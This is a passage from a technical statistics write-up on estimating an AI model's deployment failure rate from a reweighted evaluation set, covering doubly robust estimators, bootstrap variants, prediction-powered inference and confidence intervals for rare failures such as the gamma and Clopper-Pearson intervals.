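If no cell fails more than 10% of the time and deployment failures have an average weight of about 1, a deployment sample as large as the evaluation set keeps the noise in the mix to about 10% of the variance. That sample is about twice as large as the running example needs. If the failures come mostly from prompts with small weights, the sample must be larger under this rule.

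The size of the deployment sample also affects which features are worth including. Herren and Hahn point out that part of the benefit of fitted scores comes from traits that predict the outcome but not the treatment. An evaluator could likewise add a feature, such as prompt length, that predicts failure but is equally common in both samples. Within each cell, the estimate would then use the feature's frequency in the deployment sample instead of its frequency in the evaluation set, which reduces the variance only if the deployment sample has more prompts in that cell. With m = 1,000, there are 980 ordinary deployment prompts and 5,000 ordinary evaluation prompts, so adding the feature would increase the variance. If the feature's frequency differs between the samples, leaving it out causes bias, as in the jailbreak example, so the evaluator may have to include it and accept the extra variance.

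## Flexible classifiers, doubly robust estimators and the bootstrap

The sandwich variance works for weights from logistic regression and other models with a short, fixed list of coefficients. Evaluators who describe prompts by embeddings often prefer boosted trees, which sum many small decision trees, or neural networks, because these can find differences between the samples that nobody listed as features. But boosted trees are built through discrete choices, so the final fit does not solve a smooth equation that could serve as ψ1. A neural network has such an equation, but its matrix I is usually too large to invert, and training normally stops before the equation holds.

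Flexible models also learn slowly, because they have to estimate the shape of the density ratio as well as its size. Suppose the bias from errors in the weights shrinks like n^(−1/4), while the standard error shrinks like n^(−1/2). Increasing both samples a hundredfold then cuts the standard error to a tenth but the bias only to about a third. If the bias was half a standard error before the increase, a 95% interval had 92% coverage. Afterward the bias is 1.6 standard errors, and coverage falls to about 65%.

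A flexible classifier can also overfit by memorizing which sample each training prompt came from. The weights are then mostly noise, as with the near-perfect separation described earlier, even if the two samples overlap well.

The evaluator can still use the sandwich estimator by limiting the number of coefficients. The evaluator trains several networks to estimate the log of the density ratio on one part of the data, freezes them, and uses their outputs as the features φ of a logistic regression on the remaining prompts. With ten networks there are ten coefficients and an intercept, and the earlier calculation applies to the remaining prompts without retraining. The interval accounts for error in the coefficients but not in the networks. If no combination of the networks' outputs equals the true log-ratio, the estimate is biased, and the standard error does not reflect that bias.

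### The doubly robust estimator

The more common solution is to make the estimate less sensitive to the weights. The evaluator trains a second model, f̂(x), on the graded prompts to predict the probability of failure on prompt x, and computes

μ̂_DR = (1/m) Σⱼ f̂(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)(Yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)),

with j running over the deployment prompts and i over the evaluation prompts. This is the mean predicted failure in deployment plus the weighted mean residual in the evaluation set, where a residual is the graded outcome minus the prediction. If the predictions are too low for some kind of prompt, its residuals are positive on average, and the weights turn them into a correction for the deployment mix. The weights must average 1 here, or the evaluator can divide the second sum by Σŵ instead of n.

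To find the bias, treat f̂ and ŵ as fixed functions fitted on other data. The expected value of the estimate is E_q[f̂] + E_p[ŵ(f − f̂)]. Subtracting μ = E_q[f] and using w to turn the average over deployment into one over the evaluation population gives

bias = E_p[(w − ŵ)(f̂ − f)].

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) derives the same exact identity. The bias of plain weighting was E_p[(ŵ − w)f], and the doubly robust estimator replaces the failure probability f with the error in predicting it. The bias is therefore zero if either model is correct, hence the name. If both are slightly wrong, small errors in the weights cancel to first order, because the bias is a product of two small errors. Halving both errors cuts the bias to a quarter.

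In the two-cell example, the overpenalized classifier gave risky prompts 12.5% of the weight instead of 2%, and plain weighting estimated a failure rate of 1.4% instead of 0.396%. Suppose that f̂ correctly predicts 0.2% for ordinary prompts but predicts 9% for risky ones, which is one percentage point too low. Its mean prediction over deployment is 0.376%. The residuals for risky prompts average one point and have 12.5% of the weight, so they add 0.125 points, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.50%. The classifier and f̂ are both wrong, but the bias falls from 1.03 points to 0.105.

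If both models lack a feature, the second model doesn't correct the resulting bias. In the jailbreak example, adding predictions based only on the ordinary/risky label would leave the bias unchanged.

### Cross-fitting and the two-part variance

The bias formula holds only if the models come from data other than the prompts they are applied to. An outcome model that has memorized the grades has residuals of zero, so the correction disappears, and so does the uncertainty that the residuals should contribute. Cross-fitting prevents this without giving up any data:

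1. Divide the evaluation set at random into, say, five folds, keeping all prompts from one template or user together. Do the same with the deployment sample.
2. Set one fold aside. Fit ŵ to the evaluation and deployment prompts in the other four folds, and fit f̂ to the graded prompts among them.
3. Compute f̂ for every prompt in the fold set aside, and ŵ for its evaluation prompts.
4. Repeat this for each fold, so that every prompt gets its values from models that never saw it.
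5. Put these values into the formula for μ̂_DR.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) splits only the evaluation set. This is enough for estimating a mean, because f̂ is not trained on the deployment prompts and ŵ is needed only for the evaluation prompts.

The variance estimate then has two parts:

V̂ = (1/m²) Σⱼ (f̂(xⱼ) − f̄)² + (1/n²) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)²(Yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))²,

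where f̄ is the mean prediction over the deployment sample. The sum over j measures the noise in the deployment mix, and the sum over i the noise in the graded outcomes. There is no term for fitting the weights. In the sandwich, the vector G converted errors in the classifier into errors in the failure rate. With f̂ in the estimator, G becomes a weighted sum of residuals times features, which averages zero when the predictions are right, whatever the classifier.

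In the two-cell example with 1,000 deployment prompts, if f̂ is each cell's observed failure rate, the two parts correspond to the standard errors of 0.043 and 0.0625 percentage points found earlier, so the combined standard error is again 0.076 points. With a memorizing outcome model, it would have been only about 0.043 points.

The interval is valid only if the remaining bias is small compared with the standard error. Guerdan and colleagues state this as a rate condition:

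‖ŵ − w‖ · ‖f̂ − f‖ must shrink faster than 1/√m,

where the double bars denote the root-mean-square error and n and m grow in proportion. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than m^(−1/4), which many flexible models can achieve under suitable smoothness assumptions. The condition is stricter than the phrase "either one is right" suggests. If the outcome model is wrong and stays wrong, the estimate still converges as the weights improve, but the bias shrinks only as fast as their error. With a slow learner, the interval then undercovers in large samples.

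The condition is also hard to meet for rare failures. If the weights have a root-mean-square error of 0.3, the predictions need an error of at most about 0.06 points to guarantee a bias below a quarter of the 0.076-point standard error. Even the observed failure rate of the risky cell, based on 5,000 prompts, has a standard error of 0.42 points. The actual bias is usually far below the guaranteed bound, because reaching it would require the two errors to fall on the same prompts, but the evaluator can't verify from the data that they don't.

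### Rare failures that are hard to predict

If f̂ predicts the same probability c for every prompt, the self-normalized version of the estimator is c + Σŵᵢ(Yᵢ − c)/Σŵᵢ. This equals the ordinary weighted estimate μ̂ for any c, so f̂ changes the estimate only if its predictions differ between prompts.

A model that predicts fairly well which ordinary prompts fail may still improve precision very little. Suppose it flags 1% of the ordinary prompts in both samples, and these account for half of the ordinary failures. Flagged prompts then fail 10% of the time and the others 0.1%. With the deployment mix known exactly, the standard error in the two-cell example would fall only from 0.0625 to 0.061 points. Almost all of the randomness remains because 90% of flagged prompts don't fail and half of the failures are among unflagged prompts.

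*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* gives a formula for this limit. When the evaluator grades a random share r of the prompts and has cheap signals for all of them, the signals improve efficiency by a factor of

1 / [1 − (1 − r)R²],

where R² is the share of the variance in outcomes that the signals explain. The flag explains 4.9% of the variance among ordinary prompts, so it can't reduce the variance there by more than 4.9%. The same paper measured gains of 2.7 to 11 times on benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, but there wrong answers are usually far more common than one in 500.

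An AI judge that reads the model's output can predict failures better than a predictor that sees only the prompt. Using one requires running the model on the deployment prompts, but no human has to grade the outputs. Suppose the judge flags 90% of the failures on ordinary prompts and 0.1% of the successes. It then explains 58% of the variance on those prompts, and with 100,000 judged deployment prompts the standard error falls from 0.063 to 0.043 points. With only 1,000, the standard error rises from 0.076 to 0.122, because the estimate depends heavily on the three or so ordinary deployment prompts that the judge flags. PPI++, a variant of the prediction-powered inference described below, multiplies the predictions by a coefficient chosen to minimize the estimate's variance, so it can scale them down when the deployment sample is small.

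The judge's verdict doesn't have to be accurate, because f̂ can use it as one feature among others. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using AI outputs this way. In its pricing study, AI simulations of individual customers predicted a purchase 30% of the time, while the true rate was 44%. Such predictions are poor substitutes for real purchase data, but they are still useful if customers predicted to buy do so more often than the others.

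### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the standard error by repeated resampling instead of a variance formula. The evaluator draws n graded prompts with replacement from the evaluation set and m prompts with replacement from the deployment sample, refits the weights to these resamples, and recomputes the estimate. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimates serves as the standard error. The evaluator should resample prompts from the same user or template as a group.

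The bootstrap must resample both samples and refit the weights each time. The next table shows the large-sample standard error, in percentage points, for each version of the procedure with n = 10,000 and m = 1,000. The right-hand column is for the extreme case from the previous section, in which the model always fails on risky prompts and never on ordinary ones.

| Procedure | Two-cell example | Extreme case |
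|---|---|---|
| Resample both samples and refit the weights | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| Resample both samples but keep the original weights | 0.063 | 0.039 |
| Resample only the evaluation set and refit | 0.063 | 0 |
| Resample only the deployment sample and refit | 0.043 | 0.44 |

A bootstrap that keeps the original weights reproduces the fixed-weight standard error, because the deployment prompts affect μ̂ only through the weights. Resampling only the evaluation set treats the observed deployment mix as exact. In the extreme case, the estimate is the share of risky prompts in the deployment sample, so every resample gives the same estimate. Resampling only the deployment sample omits the noise in the grades. That noise accounts for most of the uncertainty in the two-cell example but none of it in the extreme case.

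*Variance Estimation for Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the bootstrap with the sandwich variance estimator for doubly robust estimates of treatment effects. The sandwich is fast to compute but needs a new derivation for each combination of models. When the models are fitted with machine learning, some packages leave out the uncertainty from fitting them. Li and colleagues warn that the sandwich variance can become greatly inflated, or impossible to compute, when features are nearly redundant, samples are small or overlap is poor. The bootstrap needs no derivation and fewer regularity conditions, but its computing time grows with the size of the data, and some resamples can lack overlap even when the original data have it.

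The two-cell example shows this last problem when the deployment sample is small. If the sample has 100 prompts, two of them risky, about 13% of resamples contain no risky prompt and give an estimate near 0.2%. If the original sample has no risky prompts, neither does any resample, and the bootstrap understates uncertainty as much as the sandwich estimator does. Similarly, an evaluation set with no failures gives an estimate of zero in every resample.

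To avoid resamples without overlap, Li and colleagues propose a "post-weighting" bootstrap, which fits the propensity scores once on the original data, keeps each person's score through all the resampling, and refits only the outcome models. The estimator here is doubly robust, which distinguishes this method from the similar-looking mistake in the second row of the table. Li and colleagues rely on a 1998 result by Hahn that, for the average treatment effect, the large-sample variance of such an estimator is the same whether the propensity score is known or estimated.

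Hahn's result doesn't directly cover AI evaluations, which have a different target population, but the two-cell example behaves the same way. With the original weights, the bootstrap gives the correct 0.076 points for a doubly robust estimate, provided it also resamples the deployment prompts, but gives 0.063 for plain weighting.

Li and colleagues also study a "wild" bootstrap, which multiplies each observation's estimated influence by a random number instead of resampling. If the random numbers have mean zero and variance one, this method reproduces the sum of squared influences on average, so it omits the same sources of error as the formula.

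The bootstrap has further difficulties with boosted trees or neural networks. Li and colleagues note that its usual justification requires the fitted functions to belong to a sufficiently small class, which excludes many flexible learners. Resampling also cannot reveal bias that comes from slow learning. In addition, a resample contains many prompts more than once. If copies of a prompt end up in different folds, the models train on prompts they are later applied to, which brings back the overfitting that cross-fitting should prevent. The evaluator should therefore assign folds by original prompt. The bootstrap can also require a lot of computation. With five folds, two models and 1,000 resamples, it takes 10,000 fits. For flexible models, the two-part variance is usually more practical, since it needs only the original ten fits.

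### Prediction-powered inference under shift

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small set of human labels with many machine predictions. Its basic estimate is the mean prediction over the unlabeled data plus the mean residual over the labeled data. This is the doubly robust formula with every weight equal to 1, so it corrects the predictions for the labeled population, which may differ from the deployment population.

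Guerdan and colleagues ran tests in which the two populations did differ, in both their conversations and their raters. They estimated the mean human rating of a system's outputs in a target population. An AI judge imitated raters with given characteristics, and the outcome model used these "persona" ratings as a feature. Some raters also failed to complete their ratings, and the method accounts for this by dividing each density ratio by the estimated probability of completion.

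The experiments used one fully synthetic dataset and two partly synthetic ones. The PRISM dataset had 1,000 real conversations, but GPT-5 rated their helpfulness from 1 to 100 in place of human raters. The DICES dataset had 300 conversations, each with 25 human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. Guerdan and colleagues varied the covariate shift, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals, followed by their average width.

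| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 6%, 0.35 | 0%, 1.49 | 0%, 0.07 |
| Weighting only | 0%, 1.00 | 0%, 2.62 | 7%, 0.10 |
| Outcome model only | 44%, 0.10 | 2%, 0.91 | 4%, 0.02 |
| PPI++ | 3%, 0.17 | 0%, 1.01 | 1%, 0.03 |
| RePPI (recalibrated PPI) | 56%, 0.19 | 66%, 1.36 | 40%, 0.05 |
| Doubly robust, density ratio and completion fitted separately | 85%, 0.21 | 82%, 1.75 | 32%, 0.06 |
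| Doubly robust, weight fitted directly | 100%, 0.28 | 93%, 1.68 | 86%, 0.09 |

All the weights in this study are fitted. The two doubly robust versions differ only in how they fit them, yet coverage on DICES was 32% with one and 86% with the other, so the quality of the weights still matters when an estimator is doubly robust. The version with higher coverage minimizes a "Riesz loss". When every rater completes the task, this is the same criterion as the least-squares importance fitting described earlier.

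The very poor results for weighting alone probably overstate its weakness. Guerdan and colleagues used the unnormalized estimator, whose average error on PRISM was 25 points on the 100-point scale. An error that large suggests that the average weight was far from 1, which self-normalization would have corrected.

Coverage also depended on the predictions, reaching the nominal level on PRISM and DICES when the artificial persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ratings. GPT-5's ratings for DICES had a correlation of only 0.43, though several real judges gave coverage comparable to that of artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6. Mean ratings are also easier to estimate than the frequency of rare failures, because every rating carries information about the mean.

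Shi and colleagues study a more complicated problem, in which a classifier learns from plentiful cheap labels, such as an AI judge's preferences, and the evaluator wants to know how well it predicts human labels in a target population that has none. One measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The data consist of three samples (human-labeled, cheaply labeled and unlabeled), and the density ratio between each labeled sample and the target needs its own correction.

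Three of the four simulation studies use known density ratios. The fourth fits them, using 4,000 human labels, 16,000 cheap labels and 80,000 unlabeled cases. Over 500 repetitions, nominal 95% intervals from the outcome models alone covered the true value 10% to 30% of the time. With both corrections, coverage was 93% to 96%, about the same as with the true ratios and outcome models. Fitting the ratios therefore had little effect on coverage, but the samples were large and the shifts moderate.

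Shi and colleagues also applied the method with fitted ratios to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The human labels came from an early period, the AI judge's labels from a middle period and the target from a later one. The estimated AUC was 0.848, with an interval from 0.814 to 0.881. The later human preferences, which the analysis had not used, gave AUCs of 0.810 and 0.812 for two versions of the fitted classifier. Both values fall just below the interval, though Shi and colleagues take the agreement as support. They also explain that the interval is for an idealized classifier trained on unlimited data, so this comparison does not directly test coverage.

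Some related methods assume that the density ratio is known. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* does so for its deployment-weighted score, which its experiments don't test. Lu and colleagues offer a weighted estimator for a known ratio and a doubly robust one for an estimated ratio. They prove that the first is more efficient than an estimator that weights the human labels alone.

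Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference*, fit the ratios but assume that the fitting error is negligible. They also start from different data, with human labels from the target population and only predictions from several other datasets. Someone evaluating an AI system could use this method after grading responses to a random sample of deployment prompts. The target residuals correct the predictions but not the weights, so errors in the weights don't cancel. The theory requires the resulting bias to shrink faster than 1/√n. Weights from an ordinary parametric fit to samples of similar size generally don't meet this requirement, because their error shrinks only at the rate 1/√n.

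The method nevertheless covered the true mean in 95.6% of 1,000 simulations under covariate shift, with both linear and nonlinear outcomes. The reported variances imply intervals about 25% and 28% narrower, respectively, than those from the 5,000 target labels alone. When the method used only the dataset closest to the target, coverage was near 99%, so the interval was too wide. This would be expected if fitting the weights had removed chance imbalance that the variance formula still included. With only the most distant dataset, coverage fell to 90% for the nonlinear outcome. That dataset has 30,000 observations, but its distribution and the target's imply an effective sample size of about 330.

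### The calibration error of a judge

An AI judge can introduce the same kind of error as fitted weights. If the evaluator uses a small labeled sample to learn how to convert the judge's scores into estimated human labels, an interval that treats the conversion as exact is too narrow. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, studied this problem with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five configurations of a language model, using labels from GPT-5 instead of people as the reference. They predict the reference label from the judge's score with a fitted curve that never decreases, and can add features such as response length.

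Intervals computed from the raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. When 5% of the responses had reference labels, uncertainty in the calibration accounted for about 90% of the total variance. An interval that ignored this uncertainty would be less than a third as wide as it should be, but it would still cover the true value about 46% of the time if the estimate were unbiased. The raw scores must therefore also have been biased.

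Landesberg and Narayan combine a bias-corrected estimate with a bootstrap that accounts for calibration error in the interval, and report coverage of about 95%. As with the weights, the calibration curve has to vary with the labels it is fitted to. They also check whether the curve transfers by testing whether its average error is zero on a small labeled sample from each configuration. A deliberately unhelpful configuration failed this test, with labels averaging 0.31 lower than the calibrated scores predicted.

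The weights in this study correct for a different shift. They compare how probable a recorded response is under two configurations, using the models' own log-probabilities, so no classifier is needed. The results don't measure the error of fitted prompt weights, but they do show that weights computed from a formula can be wrong in practice. For a copy of the original configuration, all weights should have been equal, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the number of responses.

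Self-normalized weighting ranked 38% of pairs of configurations correctly, which is worse than guessing. Generating new responses and scoring them with the calibrated judge ranked 94.4% correctly, and a doubly robust combination of the two approaches ranked 94.1% correctly. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that the weighted correction added noise rather than information because the configurations' responses overlapped so little.

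## Few or no observed failures

A better standard error doesn't guarantee a better interval. As the two-cell example showed, a sample with few failures can give an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too short. When failures are rare, this can happen often, even if the evaluator knows every weight exactly.

### An evaluation set with 100 agentic prompts

Suppose 100 of 10,000 evaluation prompts are agentic, meaning the model must use tools to carry out a task in several steps. In deployment, 20% of prompts are agentic, and the evaluator knows this share exactly.

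| | Other | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the evaluation set | 9,900 | 100 |
| Share of deployment | 80% | 20% |
| Failure rate | 0.05% | 2% |
| Expected failures | 4.95 | 2 |
| Weight | 0.81 | 20 |

The deployment failure rate is 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.44%, and agentic prompts account for 0.40 percentage points of it. But the chance that none of the 100 agentic prompts fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%. In what this section calls the unlucky sample, no agentic prompts fail and five other prompts do. The estimate is then 0.040%, with a fixed-weight standard error of 0.018 percentage points. The interval runs from 0.005% to 0.076%, so the true rate is almost six times the upper limit. For the interval to reach 0.44%, the other prompts would have to produce 42 failures instead of about five.

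The next table shows how the interval changes with the number of agentic failures. Each row also includes five other failures. Negative lower limits mean zero in practice.

| Agentic failures | Probability | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0.04% | 0.018 | 0.005% to 0.076% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.24% | 0.20 | −0.15% to 0.63% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.44% | 0.28 | −0.11% to 0.99% |
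| 4 | 9% | 0.84% | 0.40 | 0.06% to 1.62% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 1.64% | 0.56 | 0.55% to 2.73% |

The interval is too low whenever no agentic prompt fails. It is too high in about 0.1% of evaluations, when eight or more agentic prompts fail, or occasionally when seven do. Its coverage is therefore about 87%, and more than 99% of the misses understate the risk.

The intervals are unreliable because the estimate and its standard error shrink together. With *a* agentic failures, the estimate is about 0.04% + 0.2% × *a*, and the standard error is about 0.2 × √*a* percentage points. The variance formula isn't at fault, since the variance it gives, averaged over repeated evaluations, is within about 1% of the true variance. If the evaluator knew the true standard error, 0.28 percentage points, and used it every time, coverage would be 95% and all the misses would overstate the risk.

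The sandwich variance doesn't help either. Its adjustment for noise in the deployment mix depends on how much the observed failure rates differ between cells, and in the unlucky sample both rates are close to zero. With weights fitted on 1,000 deployment prompts, the standard error would still be 0.018 points.

The bootstrap has the same fault because it can only resample failures that occurred. In the unlucky sample, the middle 95% of the resampled estimates lie between about 0.01% and 0.08%. If a sample contains no failures, the interval has zero width.

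### Coverage without weights

This problem occurs even without weights, but weights make it worse. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) simulates an event with a probability of one in a million, varies the number of trials, and compares the normal interval with two older alternatives for counts. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test doesn't reject. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

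| Expected number of events | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

With five expected events, the normal interval for a Poisson count lies entirely below the true value 12.5% of the time and entirely above it only 0.5% of the time. The two-cell example from the first section, with ten expected failures on ordinary prompts, is similar to the second row. When the weights are known, its fixed-weight interval covers the true rate about 93% of the time, and most of the intervals that miss it are again too low.

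Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when coverage must be guaranteed and the Wilson interval otherwise. They also studied sampling that continues until a chosen number of events has occurred. With a target of five events, the normal interval covered the true probability 95.7% of the time, because such a sample can't end with too few events. An evaluator could do this by testing agentic prompts until five fail, which would take about 250 prompts at a failure rate of 2%.

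Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found similar problems in simulated language-model benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal interval. With 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. On a real benchmark with 20 questions, both kinds of interval had zero width for models that got everything right or everything wrong.

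The average coverage of 92.5% mostly reflects accuracies far from 0 and 1, and coverage can be much worse near those extremes. Further tests with fixed accuracies included no failure rate below 5%. At a 2% failure rate, as for the 100 agentic prompts, a binomial calculation shows that the normal interval has 87% coverage.

### Exact bounds for each cell

When the weights depend on a few cells, the evaluator can compute an exact interval for the failure rate in each one. With s failures among N prompts, the upper limit is the rate θ at which the chance of s or fewer failures is 2.5%. For s = 0 this has a simple solution:

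upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/N), or roughly 3.7/N.

For 0 failures in 100 prompts, the upper limit is 3.6%, or 3.7% by the Wilson formula. The more familiar "rule of three", 3/N, gives the one-sided 95% limit.

The cell limits can't simply be averaged with the deployment shares, because each of them has its own chance of being wrong. A safe method is to divide the allowed error among the cells. Here each cell's upper limit gets half of the 2.5%, which gives 4.29% for agentic prompts and 0.129% for the others. The combined upper limit is

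0.8 × 0.129% + 0.2 × 4.29% = 0.96%.

The same method gives a lower limit of 0.011%. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time, and in the example it does so more than 99% of the time. Giving most of the error to the agentic cell would lower the upper limit to about 0.87%, but the evaluator has to choose the split before seeing the grades.

With many cells, the method gives much wider intervals than necessary. Suppose that 10,000 evaluation prompts are spread evenly over 50 cells, deployment prompts are spread the same way, and no failures are observed. An exact interval for the whole set has an upper limit of 0.037%. Dividing the allowed error probability among the 50 cells, with 200 prompts in each, raises that limit to 3.7%.

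Exact intervals also require independent prompts. If the 100 agentic prompts came from ten templates and all prompts from a template succeeded or failed together, the data would amount to 0 failures in 10 trials. The upper limit for the agentic failure rate would then be 31% instead of 3.6%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered questions, intervals based on the usual clustered standard errors still undercovered in small samples. Only intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters came close to nominal coverage at every sample size.

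### Beta distributions for each cell

For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s failures in N prompts, the rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + N − s) distribution.

To apply this to a weighted estimate, an evaluator can draw a failure rate for each cell from its Beta distribution, average the rates using the deployment shares as weights, and repeat several thousand times. In the unlucky sample, the middle 95% of the results range from 0.04% to 0.77%. Coverage in the example is about 95%, and nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate overstate the risk.

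This result depends on having only two cells. The starting assumption acts like one extra failure and one extra success in every cell. If a model never failed in 50 equal cells of 200 prompts each, the evaluator would still report an interval for the failure rate from about 0.37% to 0.64%. A starting distribution concentrated on low rates would reduce this effect, but the evaluator would have to justify it, and with so few failures it would largely determine the answer.

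### Log and logit scales

A common way to keep the limits of an interval positive is to compute it for the logarithm of the rate. SAS's *The STDRATE Procedure* gives this interval for weighted rates in epidemiology. Since the standard error of log μ̂ is approximately the standard error of μ̂ divided by μ̂, the limits are

μ̂ × exp(±1.96 × SE/μ̂).

On the log scale, the interval's limits in the unlucky sample are 0.017% and 0.097%. Changing the scale can't make up for the agentic failures missing from that sample. Coverage falls to about 83%, because the log scale raises the lower limit, which then exceeds the true rate when there are five or more agentic failures. The logit scale gives nearly the same limits for rates this small. Neither scale works when there are no failures, because the estimate is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

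### Effective sample sizes in binomial formulas

Another approach is to treat the weighted sample as a smaller unweighted one. The evaluator computes an effective sample size n*, multiplies it by μ̂ to get an effective number of failures, and puts both numbers into the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson formula. The effective number of failures doesn't have to be a whole number, because the Clopper–Pearson limits are percentiles of Beta distributions, whose parameters can be fractional.

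The result depends on which effective sample size the evaluator uses. The usual formula, which uses only the weights, gives about 2,150. In the unlucky sample, this means 0.87 effective failures, and both binomial formulas give an upper limit of 0.25%. Coverage with Clopper–Pearson is only about 73%, lower than for the normal interval. As in the first section's example with the two mixes swapped, the weights-only formula overstates the precision because the failures fall mostly on prompts with large weights. This evaluation is as precise as a random sample of about 560 deployment prompts.

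Survey statisticians often use the Korn–Graubard interval, which derives the effective sample size from the estimated variance:

n* = μ̂(1 − μ̂)/V̂.

On average this describes the precision much better, but it fails in the unlucky sample because V̂ is far too small. The effective sample size n* is about 12,350, more than the number of prompts tested, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.094%. Some versions cap n* at the actual sample size, which raises the limit only to about 0.10%. Coverage in the example is about 85%. With no failures, n* is undefined (zero divided by zero), so the evaluator needs a separate rule.

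### The gamma interval

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they adjust a death rate for age. They weight the deaths in each age group to match a standard population, and a group with few people can have a large weight and no deaths. *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates* (Fay and Feuer, 1997) develops an interval for this case that treats the failures in each cell as a Poisson count, which is accurate when failures are rare.

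Let uᵢ be the weight of prompt i divided by the sum of all the weights, so that one failure on prompt i adds uᵢ to the estimate. Let y be the sum of uᵢ over the failures, which is the estimate μ̂ itself, and let v be the sum of uᵢ² over the failures. The largest uᵢ in the whole evaluation set, whether or not that prompt failed, is u_max. Then

- the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean y and variance v
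- the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean y + u_max and variance v + u_max²

The upper limit thus allows for one more failure on the most heavily weighted prompt. In the example, u_max is 0.2 percentage points. The unlucky sample has y = 0.040%, so the second distribution has a mean of 0.240% and a standard deviation of 0.20 points. The interval is 0.013% to 0.76%. With no failures, the upper limit is 3.69 × u_max, or 0.74%. An exact interval that ignored the weights would have an upper limit of 0.037% for 0 failures in 10,000 prompts.

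The gamma interval covers the true rate about 98% of the time in the example. When all the weights are equal, it reduces to the exact Poisson interval.

Fay and Feuer tested the gamma interval on Michigan birth records that resemble the agentic example. They estimated the rate of Down syndrome among children who were at least the fifth-born, weighted to match the age distribution of all mothers. There were 740 cases, but none among the 327 births to mothers under 20, an age group weighted more than 30 times as heavily as any other. One case in that group would have raised the estimate from 75.5 to 110.2 per 100,000. The gamma interval had an upper limit of 188.3, while two competing methods had upper limits of only about 84.

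In 10,000 simulated data sets based on these records, the upper limits of the two competing methods fell below the true rate 16% and 20% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%, while the gamma limit never did. The competing limits were too low this often, despite the large total number of cases, because the heavily weighted group was so small.

Nobody has proved that the gamma interval always reaches its stated coverage. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, call this claim a conjecture that simulations continue to support. They compared the gamma interval with three narrower versions on sparse county death records from the United States, and coverage sometimes fell below 95% for all three narrower versions.

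In the unlucky sample, the upper limit depends heavily on the version. The Tiwari version replaces u_max with an average over the cells and gives 0.53%. The Anderson–Rosenberg version, which the US National Center for Health Statistics uses for rates based on fewer than 100 deaths, omits u_max and gives 0.094%, no better than Korn–Graubard.

*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) adapts the original gamma interval to weighted survey proportions, which are more like a weighted failure rate than death rates are. When prompts are weighted individually instead of by cell, a single very large weight determines u_max and can make the upper limit too high to be useful.

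### Empirical likelihood

Empirical likelihood avoids assuming a normal or gamma distribution. It gives each graded prompt a probability pᵢ, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and asks how far they must depart from 1/n to make a candidate rate μ fit the data. The condition for a fit is

Σ pᵢwᵢ(Yᵢ − μ) = 0.

The evaluator finds the probabilities pᵢ that have the largest product while meeting this condition. The 95% interval contains every μ for which −2 Σ log(n·pᵢ) is at most 3.84.

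The resulting interval can be asymmetric and never includes negative rates, but the method can only shift probability between observed outcomes. In the unlucky sample, the interval runs from 0.014% to 0.087%, and its coverage in the example is about 85%. If no prompt fails, only μ = 0 satisfies the condition, so the interval has no width.

### Finite-sample bounds for bounded weights

Some methods guarantee coverage at any sample size if the weights are known and never exceed a known bound B, which is 20 in the example. The most familiar of these methods, Hoeffding's inequality, is useless here because it would add 27 percentage points to the estimate.

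In *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) describe two much tighter methods. The first is rejection sampling, which they credit to Park and colleagues (2022). The evaluator keeps each graded prompt with probability w/B. If the evaluation set is a random sample, the kept prompts are a random sample from deployment, so the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval applies.

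In the example, this keeps all 100 agentic prompts and about 400 of the other 9,900. Usually none of the five failures in the unlucky sample is kept, and the upper limit for 0 failures in 500 is 0.74%. About 18% of the time at least one is kept, and if exactly one is kept, the limit is 1.1%. Two evaluators with the same data can therefore report different intervals.

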